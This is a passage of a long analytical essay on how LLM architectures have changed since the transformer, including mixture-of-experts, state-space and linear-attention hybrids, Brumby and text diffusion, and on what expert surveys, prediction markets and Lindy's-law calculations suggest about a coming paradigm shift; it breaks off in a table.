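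Critics and supporters of neural networks who got the timing wrong mostly expected change too soon. Brooks counts nearly seventy years from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 to the breakthrough of 2012, and another decade to today's LLMs. But once a method clearly works, people adopt it quickly. LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first good results in speech recognition, practically every phone used a neural network for it. A year without visible change is therefore weak evidence about the next two years.

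Six resolved cases are a small sample, and not a random one, because the predictions came from famous people and writers remember the ones that look foolish. If someone found four forgotten predictions in old conference proceedings that had come true, the score would rise from two out of six to six out of ten. The cases also influenced one another. The United States and Britain started their own programmes out of fear of the Fifth Generation, and Marcus cited Hinton's capsule paper as a sign that a leading figure had begun to see the same limits.

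The sample also contains nobody who predicted that nothing would change. If deep learning, transformers and reasoning models count as the only major changes, someone who made that prediction every January from 1990 to 2025 would have been right in 33 of 36 years (92%) but would have missed all three changes.

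## What has changed inside leading AI systems since 2017

The large language models of 2026 still use deep learning and run on digital chips. Almost every one whose design is public also uses attention. But engineers have replaced most of the parts, and in some of the largest models three quarters of the layers no longer use ordinary attention.

### What outsiders can see

The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their designs secret. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model but withheld its size and the details of its design. Outsiders have to estimate even the number of parameters (weights). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates it from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce. Its estimates for four versions of Kimi K2, each with 1 trillion parameters, range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. Anthropic has not published a figure for its Claude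 models, so estimates for them can't be checked, and the paper's entry for their design is blank.

Most evidence about design therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds K3 close to the frontier on popular benchmarks. On one test of knowledge work, only Claude Fable 5 did better. A closed laboratory could be using a secret design, but K3's results suggest that a company can get close to the frontier without one.

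### The parts that changed

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka notes how structurally similar the models of 2024 and 2025 still are to GPT-2, from 2019. The similarity is harder to see in K3, whose layer counts come from *Kimi K3*, the page Moonshot AI published with the weights.

| | GPT-2 XL (2019) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 2.8 trillion |
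| Share that works on each token | All | 3.7% |
| Layers with full attention | 48 of 48 | 24 of 93 |
| Context window | 1,024 tokens | About 1 million tokens |
| Training method | Gradient-based | Gradient-based |
| Hardware | Digital chips | Digital chips |

The second row is the result of a mixture of experts. Engineers split the bulkiest part of a layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token:

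y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_kE_k(x)

Here x describes the token, E₁ to E_k are the chosen experts and the g's are the weights the router gives them. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, so it can store as much as a huge model while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

Attention also now needs less computation and memory. For every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving most weight to the best matches. The model has to keep all those keys and values in memory while it generates text. Engineers have reduced this memory use by sharing keys and values between parts of a layer, by compressing them, and by limiting most layers to the last few hundred or few thousand tokens. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro, the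 November 2026 update, has a small program that selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for the attention layers to use, or about 0.2% of a million-token text.

The biggest change in training is reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and each attempt gets a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, training then changes the weights in the direction

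Σ (r_i − r̄) · ∇ log p(attempt i)

where r̄ is the average reward and p is the probability that the model gave to the attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25. The successful attempts get a factor of 0.75 and become more likely, while the failures get −0.25 and become less likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning.

Companies teach models to use tools in much the same way, after first showing them examples. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a large open model, Nvidia collected about 370,000 conversations in which another model typed commands into a computer terminal, read the results and continued. Nvidia also used research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Most of the examples came from other companies' models, including DeepSeek's, so a model with a new design can start learning these skills from existing models' examples.

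Other laboratories have changed their designs much less. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a series of open models from November, with up to 375 billion parameters, that "retains the established Transformer" of 2017. The two largest use a mixture of experts, and three of the smaller ones take their depth and width from Alibaba's Qwen3.

The chips are still digital too, but they now use fewer bits for each number. Nvidia trained most of Nemotron 3 Ultra with four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and found that the training error was on average less than 0.4% higher than with 16-bit numbers. None of these models uses neuromorphic chips.

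### Models with a running memory

The main rival to attention is the state-space model, with its fixed-size summary of the text so far. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, the summary h changes with each token x:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

In a state-space model, A controls how much of the old summary to keep, B what to add and C what to read out. Earlier state-space models used the same A, B and C for every token. Mamba computes them from the token itself, so it can store a name and leave out a filler word. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

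Linear attention arrives at nearly the same mechanism from the transformer's side. It keeps queries, keys and values but adds them into one matrix S, where old entries can interfere with new ones, as codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains. A refinement called DeltaNet writes only the difference between what the memory returns for a key and what it ought to return:

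S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

If the memory holds "capital: Bonn" and the text now gives "capital: Berlin", an update with β at 1 replaces Bonn with Berlin, whereas plain linear attention would leave a blend of both. K3's version also lets each of the matrix's 128 rows fade at its own rate. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* traces this running memory to Mamba and the queries, keys and values to the transformer.

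A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. In 2024 Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse when they had to copy something exactly, such as a number from a telephone directory in the prompt. A hybrid, with a few attention layers among the Mamba layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

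Pure Mamba models and most other networks without attention have hardly grown beyond that size. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* classifies 101 mostly open models, and only one, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, has no attention. Another 21 mix attention with a running memory. The catalogue isn't a random sample and includes several models from the same families, but selection would struggle to explain a ratio of 21 mixed models to one without attention.

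### Hybrids at full size

The best comparison of a hybrid with a transformer is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers rebuilt Olmo 3, the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, with running-memory layers in place of three quarters of its attention layers, and kept the training as similar as they could. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. For a text of 32,000 tokens, each new layer needs about 1 megabyte of memory, compared with 16 megabytes for the layer it replaced and 512 for a layer with standard full attention.

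The hybrid did worse than Olmo 3 on some tests. After the main stage of training, it scored 17.1 on code, while Olmo 3 scored 19.6. It overtook Olmo 3 in the next stage, but by then it had received somewhat different data. The researchers also tested how well both models found and used information in long texts, after extending their context windows by the same method. The hybrid led 76.9 to 70.9 at 64,000 tokens but trailed 92.8 to 95.8 at 4,000.

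Among the largest Mamba hybrids are Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS of 2025, with 560 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. Nvidia reports that Ultra is about as accurate as other large open models and produces output much faster, at 5.9 times the speed of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5. These speeds clearly depend on more than the type of layer. The advantage is smallest over Qwen3.5, which is itself a hybrid, while the other two use attention in every layer, but Nvidia ran its own model on different software from the others. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on the next size down, reports up to 7.5 times the speed of a smaller Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid, and only 2.2 times that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a transformer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also reports equal or better accuracy and higher speed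 at 30 billion parameters, and Nvidia kept the design for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

Kimi K3 is about five times as large again. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Moonshot first tried the same arrangement in a model of 48 billion parameters, then enlarged it 58-fold and kept attention in about a quarter of the layers. There is no comparable transformer to measure K3 against. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its computing power as K2 did, but K3 also has new experts, new data and a new training recipe, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the running memory. The evidence that this design doesn't reduce quality comes from the smaller model, which matched full attention, according to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025).

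According to the same survey, MiniMax had built large hybrids with linear attention but returned to full attention for its M2 model in 2025. Its engineers explained that the hybrids had looked fine on standard tests but did worse on multi-step reasoning once the models were large. Its later M3 model uses sparse attention, which saves computation and still looks up individual tokens.

### Brumby: attention removed after training

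In October 2025 the start-up Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a model without attention, and said it had cost about $4,000 to train. The company started with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, an already trained transformer, replaced every attention layer with a mechanism called power retention, and briefly continued training.

Ordinary attention weights each earlier value by an exponential function of how well its key k matches the query q, which forces the model to keep every key. Power retention uses a power of the match instead. With a power of 2, the match splits into two parts:

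(q · k)² = φ(q) · φ(k)

where φ(k) lists the products of all pairs of numbers in k. The model can then add each value, combined with its φ(k), into a single matrix and forget the token. If k has 128 numbers there are 8,256 different products, so this memory is far larger than that of linear attention, though still fixed in size.

The retraining took 60 hours on 32 H100 processors, or 1,920 processor-hours, which does come to about $4,000 at $2 an hour. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 14-billion-parameter model needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 2.1 million hours to do them, at a cost of $4.2 million at the same hourly price. The published cost leaves out about 99.9% of the computing used to train the model, as well as the research behind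 both designs. Manifest AI acknowledged that it could not have trained Brumby from scratch for that money.

In the company's own tests, Brumby scored higher than Qwen3-14B on a set of mathematics problems but much lower on a difficult test of knowledge. So a network can lose attention and still keep much of what it learned with it. The results don't show whether it could have learned as much without attention from the start.

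### Text diffusion

An LLM normally writes from left to right, one token at a time. A text diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network learns to predict the hidden ones from the visible ones. To write, the network predicts every blank at once, keeps its most probable predictions, and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. If it fills 256 blanks in 32 rounds, it needs an eighth as many passes as a model that writes token by token, although each pass involves more work.

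Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion of May 2025 produced 1,479 tokens a second. In Google's comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small conventional model, it scored slightly better on one set of programming problems (30.9% against 28.5%) and much worse on hard science questions (40.4% against 56.5%). The largest well-documented diffusion language model is LLaDA2.0, which the Chinese company Ant Group brought to 100 billion parameters in December 2025. Its average scores were close to those of a Qwen3 transformer with 30 billion parameters. Like Brumby, it began as a finished conventional model.

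The network inside a text diffusion model is usually a transformer, with attention in both directions. If diffusion became the standard method, it would change the order in which models generate text but leave the rest of deep learning in place.

### Do rivals get absorbed?

One explanation for why the transformer has lasted is that its builders adopt the best parts of each rival before the rival can replace it. The history of these models fits this explanation well. Google researchers used a mixture of experts in a large recurrent network, the kind of model that transformers displaced, some months before the transformer appeared. About a year and a half after Mamba appeared, Hunyuan-TurboS, a model with 560 billion parameters, combined Mamba's running memory with attention. Aidan Gomez gave the same explanation for why his prediction that state-space models would win had failed.

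Steven Byrnes objects that a transformer has a fixed stack of layers. The newest model relevant to this objection is GLM-5.4, from November 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes how it sends each token through 28 of its 78 layers twice, for 106 layer passes in all. That number is still fixed, so the formal limit on a single pass remains, but engineers have also begun to add depth by reusing layers, as the recurrent designs do.

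"Absorbed" may be the wrong word for K3, however. If three quarters of a model's layers keep a running memory, one could equally say that a recurrent network has absorbed attention. Another hybrid in Raschka's catalogue, with 560 billion parameters, has seven running-memory layers for each attention layer. If the share of attention layers keeps falling, the transformer will have been replaced gradually, without ever losing to a rival design. People who bet on its survival therefore need to agree in writing on how much attention a model must use to count as a transformer.

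Leading AI systems can absorb a rival as a new layer only if it runs on the same chips and lets the training program calculate how a change in the layer's weights would affect the error. Mamba and DeltaNet meet both conditions, but a culture of living neurons meets neither.

### Or does investment shut them out?

The competing explanation is that companies have spent so much on transformers that they no longer try anything else. Merrill and colleagues support a mild form of this, writing that there was no consensus on whether hybrids were worth the cost and risk of switching. Nvidia's experience shows the risk. The training of its hybrid model Nemotron 3 Ultra went wrong twice. Engineers traced the first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, to rounding in one step of the calculation. They never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion, and ended the training earlier than planned.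 Nothing ties either failure to the model's Mamba layers, but a manager who wants to avoid surprises will prefer a design that others have already trained at that size.

The strong form of the claim is wrong, because Moonshot, Alibaba, Nvidia and Ant Group have all used hybrid designs in large models. Testing a hybrid is also cheap by the industry's standards. The computing for Olmo Hybrid's main training run would cost about $350,000, by the same arithmetic as for Qwen3. Retraining an existing model, as Manifest AI did, costs even less.

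A shortage of chips may even encourage experiments. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, suggests that Moonshot has thousands of older Nvidia chips but no large systems of the newest ones, and it starts from this limit to explain K3's design. That is an informed guess, since Moonshot hasn't disclosed how many chips it used.

Poor performance, rather than lock-in, explains why some alternative methods are missing from leading systems. Pure Mamba models, for example, stayed small after a fair test showed that they were weak at exact recall. Lock-in is a more plausible explanation for the absence of methods that need different chips or don't use gradients, because nobody has tested them at a scale that would allow a fair comparison. Leading systems can't provide that evidence because they don't use these methods.

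### What the scores add

Capabilities rose quickly while the basic method stayed the same. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to the visual puzzles on which OpenAI's reasoning models had improved sharply. o3 solved 3.0% of it in May 2025, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% in July 2026.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model treats the expected score on a test as

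score = 1 / (1 + e^{−a(C − D)})

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty and a how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The best score on the index went from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year. The formula also shows why a single test can exaggerate a change. When C is far below D the score hardly moves, and as C passes D it shoots up, even if C is growing at a constant rate. ARC-AGI-2 went through its steep part in 14 months.

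These gains count against the claim that scaling has stopped working. If it had, the best scores should have levelled off by now, or risen only after a change of paradigm. But the gains don't show how much of the improvement came from larger models, because companies also added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and more efficient designs. The figures above are therefore consistent with the narrower claim that bigger text predictors have reached their limit.

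The scores also don't prove that the present method leads to AGI. No value of the index corresponds to AGI, since Epoch fixes its scale by setting two existing models at 130 and 150. The tests consist mostly of tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A good benchmark score can also mislead. K3 came close to the frontier on popular tests, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that an independent British test found its hacking skills far behind those of the leading models, and that its mathematics lagged too. One possible reason is that K3 learned partly by imitating stronger models, which would help most on the kinds of task included in their examples.

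## What surveys, prediction markets and bets say

Benchmark scores can't show whether the present method leads to AGI, so writers on the subject often turn to what researchers expect. One much-quoted figure comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

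### What 76% of the researchers doubted

Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. About 20% were students. The people who build the largest models mostly work for companies, so they could have been only a small part of the sample.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot). If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. AAAI warns that the respondents on embodied AI selected themselves.

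An answer of "unlikely" is also ambiguous. Demis Hassabis, who expects AGI to take one or two breakthroughs on top of today's large models, could honestly have chosen it, and so could Yann LeCun, who regards LLMs as a dead end. The 76% therefore combines people who expect additions to today's systems with people who expect their replacement. The question had no date, so a respondent might expect a new paradigm in 2027, in 2090 or never.

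Journalists made the result sound more specific than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models", as did The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Fortune (2025) set the figure beside LeCun's statement that scaling up LLMs won't produce human-level AI, and wrote that most academics appeared to back him. That is a fair inference about LLMs, which are one of the current approaches. But LeCun's own JEPAs arguably are too, so the survey doesn't support his alternative.

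Gary Marcus could claim more support from the questions on reasoning. About 62% of respondents thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. The 50% threshold is hard to interpret, because an LLM that writes a short program and runs it might count as mostly neural by the number of its parts but mostly symbolic by where the answer came from. Gemini's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad four months later, without a symbolic prover, counts against the majority's view, at least for mathematics.

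The survey report covers 17 topics, including hardware but not biological computing, so it provides no evidence for computing with living neurons. The closest questions were in the section on embodied AI, where 80% of those who answered thought it helpful to learn from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Someone can hold that view and still want to run everything on silicon, as Jeff Hawkins and Steven Byrnes do.

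### The reasons experts wrote down

A forecast with a number and a date is easier to check than an answer of "unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has collected such forecasts since the summer of 2025. Its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answers new questions every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

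Panelists also explain their answers, and some of their explanations are about new paradigms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a round from August and September 2025 that included a question on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which people had solved one. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts put the chance at 95% or more, and another tenth put it at 10% or less.

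Most panelists with high estimates thought modest improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially if the models worked with mathematicians and with tools such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. Those with low estimates often argued that LLMs fundamentally can't do such work. Several said it would take "entirely new architectures", and neurosymbolic systems came up more than once. One panelist suspected that surpassing human experts is a different problem from matching them, because reinforcement learning needs problems whose solutions can be scored. The same disagreement appeared in answers to a question about how many scientific papers would involve AI by 2030. Some panelists with low estimates thought AI would need a new architecture before it could help with every part of research.

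These explanations show what separates optimists from pessimists, but not how many experts expect a new paradigm, because the institute summarises them with words like "frequently" and "multiple" instead of giving counts. Panelists could also have given low estimates for reasons unrelated to architecture. Many pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution is published, which they thought almost ruled out 2027 and 2030 whatever the technology.

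Of the 277 experts in that round, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. That mix suits questions about how AI will affect society, but most of the panel would have to rely on what others say about whether a transformer can invent new mathematical concepts.

### AGI by 2050, by any method

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the question defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

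Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The dates look earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

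| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The results are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. By this calculation, the chance of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

These forecasts don't show how AGI will work. A panelist who expects larger LLMs to get there in 2045 and one who expects a brain-like algorithm to do it that year would give the same answer. A late date leaves more time for a change of method, but panelists may have chosen late dates for other reasons, such as the strict definition of AGI. A system that outperformed nearly all professionals but failed in one occupation, or cost six times as much as a person, wouldn't qualify.

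So far the experts have tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three, according to a note under the post.

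Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a software task that a model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

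These errors weaken forecasts that rest on the limits of LLMs, but they don't show that the experts' AGI dates are too late, because AGI as the institute defines it would require success in every occupation at once, not just on one kind of task.

### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first round of its survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A critic objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), that the survey had not asked for probabilities. It had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

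Two invented experts show the difference. Ana is sure that opinion will be divided and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Ben thinks there is a 23% chance that rapid progress will be so obvious that everyone chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. His average expectation is

0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

so both may write down 23%. But Ana sees almost no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's majority choice, and Ben puts it at 23%. The vote share equals the probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous.

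One of the report's authors replied that asking what the panel will say lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on a matter that no public record can settle. After another blogger, titotal, took up the argument, the institute changed its wording by early December 2025, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this fault, since it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

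The critic complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load the dishwasher in some homes. No scenario had AI stagnating. The institute's author answered that panelists only had to pick the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. That is a reasonable defence for a question about society in general. But someone who expects LLMs to stall completely and someone who expects modest improvement would both choose "slow", so the question can't measure how many panelists share LeCun's view of LLMs.

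Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. In the same discussion, the critic cites an AI Impacts survey where the median date for machines outperforming people moved by 69 years when the question asked about whole occupations rather than tasks. The institute's author replied that the two questions may not mean the same thing. If so, a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by..." could refer to either date, and readers would need to check which.

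### The bet on attention

According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, two computer scientists bet in 2022 on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet that it would be true. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against it. Rush is an unlikely opponent, because he wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, a line-by-line guide from which many programmers learned how the transformer works. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the transformer was obviously useful for translation from the start, but that he couldn't have foreseen how important it would become in other areas. He also knew one of its main rivals well, having written a guide to S4, an early state-space model.

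The bet is still open. Frankle looks likely to win if "Transformer-like" covers any model that uses attention, because almost every leading model with a public design does. But the proposition doesn't define the term. One trader reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts and being told that such a model counts if its experts are transformers. Another asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, but neither bettor gave a ruling. Hybrids have grown since then. If one like Kimi K3, which uses full attention in only about a quarter of its layers, led the benchmarks, both men could claim to have won.

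Secrecy is a further difficulty, since settling the bet may require someone to take a company's word for what its model contains.

### Why one wager had two prices

People can forecast the outcome on two sites, Manifold and Metaculus. Manifold users trade shares with play money called mana. A share that pays 100 mana if the answer is yes costs 64 mana when the market probability is 64%. Metaculus users enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them and scores each user's accuracy.

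Manifold's market stood at 64% on 19 April 2026, while Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in the autumn of 2025. The different dates don't explain the gap, because Manifold's market was even lower, at 56%, in August 2025.

Few people took part on either site. Metaculus had 19 forecasters. A year earlier, the question, written by will_aldred and elifland, had 13 forecasters and the figure was 72%. Manifold had 129 traders, but only three had joined since August 2025, and people had traded only about 2,000 mana over those eight months. Two new users could have supplied all of that, because Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana.

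Someone who believed the Metaculus figure could buy shares at 64 and expect them to be worth 98 on average, a gain of 53% in less than nine months. That would attract traders if real money were at stake, but hardly anyone has a reason to make the trade with play money.

Traders may also have worried about how the bettors would treat hybrids. Suppose everyone agreed on a 98% chance that the leading models would use at least some attention, but thought that a hybrid would be as likely to count against the transformer as for it. If q is the chance that hybrids lead, the price should be

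0.98 − 0.5 × q

q would have to be 68% to bring this down to 0.64. That would have been a bold forecast in April 2026, since nobody had shown that hybrids were about to take over most benchmarks. So the unclear rule probably explains part of the gap, and thin trading much of the rest. One trader who had bet against the transformer gave a different reason for selling. He now expected researchers to stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

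### Other markets, other definitions

Three more Manifold markets are about the transformer's future, and each uses a different standard for whether it has been replaced. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art) resolves to no only if the leading design differs from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. If the result is too close to call, it resolves to yes.

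Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* has the most detailed rules. Under these rules, a model that combines self-attention with recurrent layers counts as transformer-like, so Kimi K3 seems to qualify. In Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" counts as a new architecture if the model is also much better than earlier LLMs in some important way. Text diffusion could also count as new, but a mixture of experts could not.

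| Question | Site and date | People | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-like model leads most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 19 | 98% |
| The same | Manifold, April 2026 | 129 | 64% |
| Transformers still lead language modelling by 2026 | Manifold, December 2025 | 70 | 97% |
| Most capable public model at the end of 2027 is transformer-like | Manifold, September 2025 | 10 | 63% |
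| Significant advance in architecture by 2027 | Manifold, August 2025 | 3 | 46% |

Under these definitions, one very strong hybrid could count as a transformer in the market for the end of 2027 and as a new architecture in the market with three traders. Both markets would then resolve yes, so a 63% chance that transformers survive doesn't contradict a 46% chance of a significant change.

The 97% is the most informative Manifold figure because the rule was clear and 70 people had traded. But it dates from less than three weeks before the market closed, when little time was left for a surprise. One trader had bet on yes because he doubted that the large laboratories would pay for a big training run on a new design.

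The market for the end of 2027 stood at 63%, about the same as the market on the wager. Its rules specify in advance how to treat hybrids, which the wager market's rules leave open, but its price still means little because only ten people had traded, for a total of 371 mana. The market also can't resolve until somebody knows the winning model's design, so traders could wait for years if a company keeps it secret.

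### A price for living neurons

None of these questions covers living neurons or neuromorphic chips. The Metaculus forecast gives a 98% chance that a transformer-like model will lead on 1 January 2027, which leaves at most 2% for all the alternatives combined, from pure state-space models to neurons in a dish. The forecast doesn't extend to 2040, by which time advocates of biological computing hope to have trained their neuron cultures.

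A survey could ask about 2040 directly, but it would have to elicit very small probabilities, which people find hard to express. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. If a pollster asked for the percentage chance that living neurons will run most AI by 2040, many people might likewise write 1% or 5% because no smaller number comes to mind. The pollster could at least measure the effect of the format by asking a random half of the sample for a percentage and the other half for odds.

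## How forecasters put a date on a paradigm shift

Some forecasters calculate a date for the next paradigm from something they can count, such as the years since the last big discovery or the growth of computing power, instead of polling people. Scott Alexander did this in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a reply to people who say that AGI is remote because LLMs can't become AGI without a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but denies that AGI must therefore be remote. He puts the chance of a shift as large as the transformer at 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For a shift as large as deep learning, he puts it at 25% within five years and 50% within sixteen.

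### Where the nine years come from

Alexander gets these numbers from Lindy's law, the rule that we should expect something of unknown lifespan to last about as long again as it already has. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) traces the idea to the journalist Albert Goldman, who used it as social commentary about 60 years ago. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982.

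Nobody has made a discovery as large as the transformer for A = 9 years. Suppose we have no idea when this period will end, so today could equally well be any moment in it. The share of the period that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The period will last more than t further years only if that share is smaller than A/(A + t), so

P(more than t further years) = A / (A + t)

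The chance of still waiting, A/(A + t), is 50% when t equals A, so the median wait is nine years. The chance that the shift has already come reaches 25% when A/(A + t) = 3/4, which happens when t is a third of A, or three years. For deep learning, where A is 16 years, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is a little over five years.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same formula another way. Suppose a shift has the same chance k of arriving every year, but nobody knows k, and every value from 0 up to some maximum K is equally plausible. If we knew k, the chance of waiting more than T years would be e^(−kT). Averaged over all the possible values, it is

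S(T) = (1 − e^(−KT)) / (KT) ≈ 1 / (KT)

After A years without a shift, the chance of going another t years without one is S(A + t)/S(A), which is again about A/(A + t). In this version, the expected wait grows because each year without a shift is evidence that k is small, not because discoveries get harder with time.

This only works if k could be almost zero. If a forecaster is sure that thousands of well-paid researchers have at least a 5% chance of success each year, their median estimate of the remaining wait can't exceed 14 years, however long the wait has been so far.

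### Nine years, two years or fifty-nine

The formula gives a 10% chance that the next shift as large as the transformer takes more than 81 years. The average wait is infinite, because very long waits don't become rare fast enough. In a companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander says that a process continues "on average" about as long as it has already, but his calculation there uses the median. Mandelbrot's original wording was about the average. Ord points out that the median and average versions are incompatible. If the average remaining time has to equal the current age A, the chance of lasting at least t more years is (A/(A + t))². The median wait for the next transformer then falls from nine years to 3.7, and the time by which the chance of a shift reaches 25% falls from three years to 1.4.

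The choice of starting date makes an even larger difference. Here are the results for four entries on Alexander's own list of discoveries:

| Latest comparable discovery | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with intermediate steps, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
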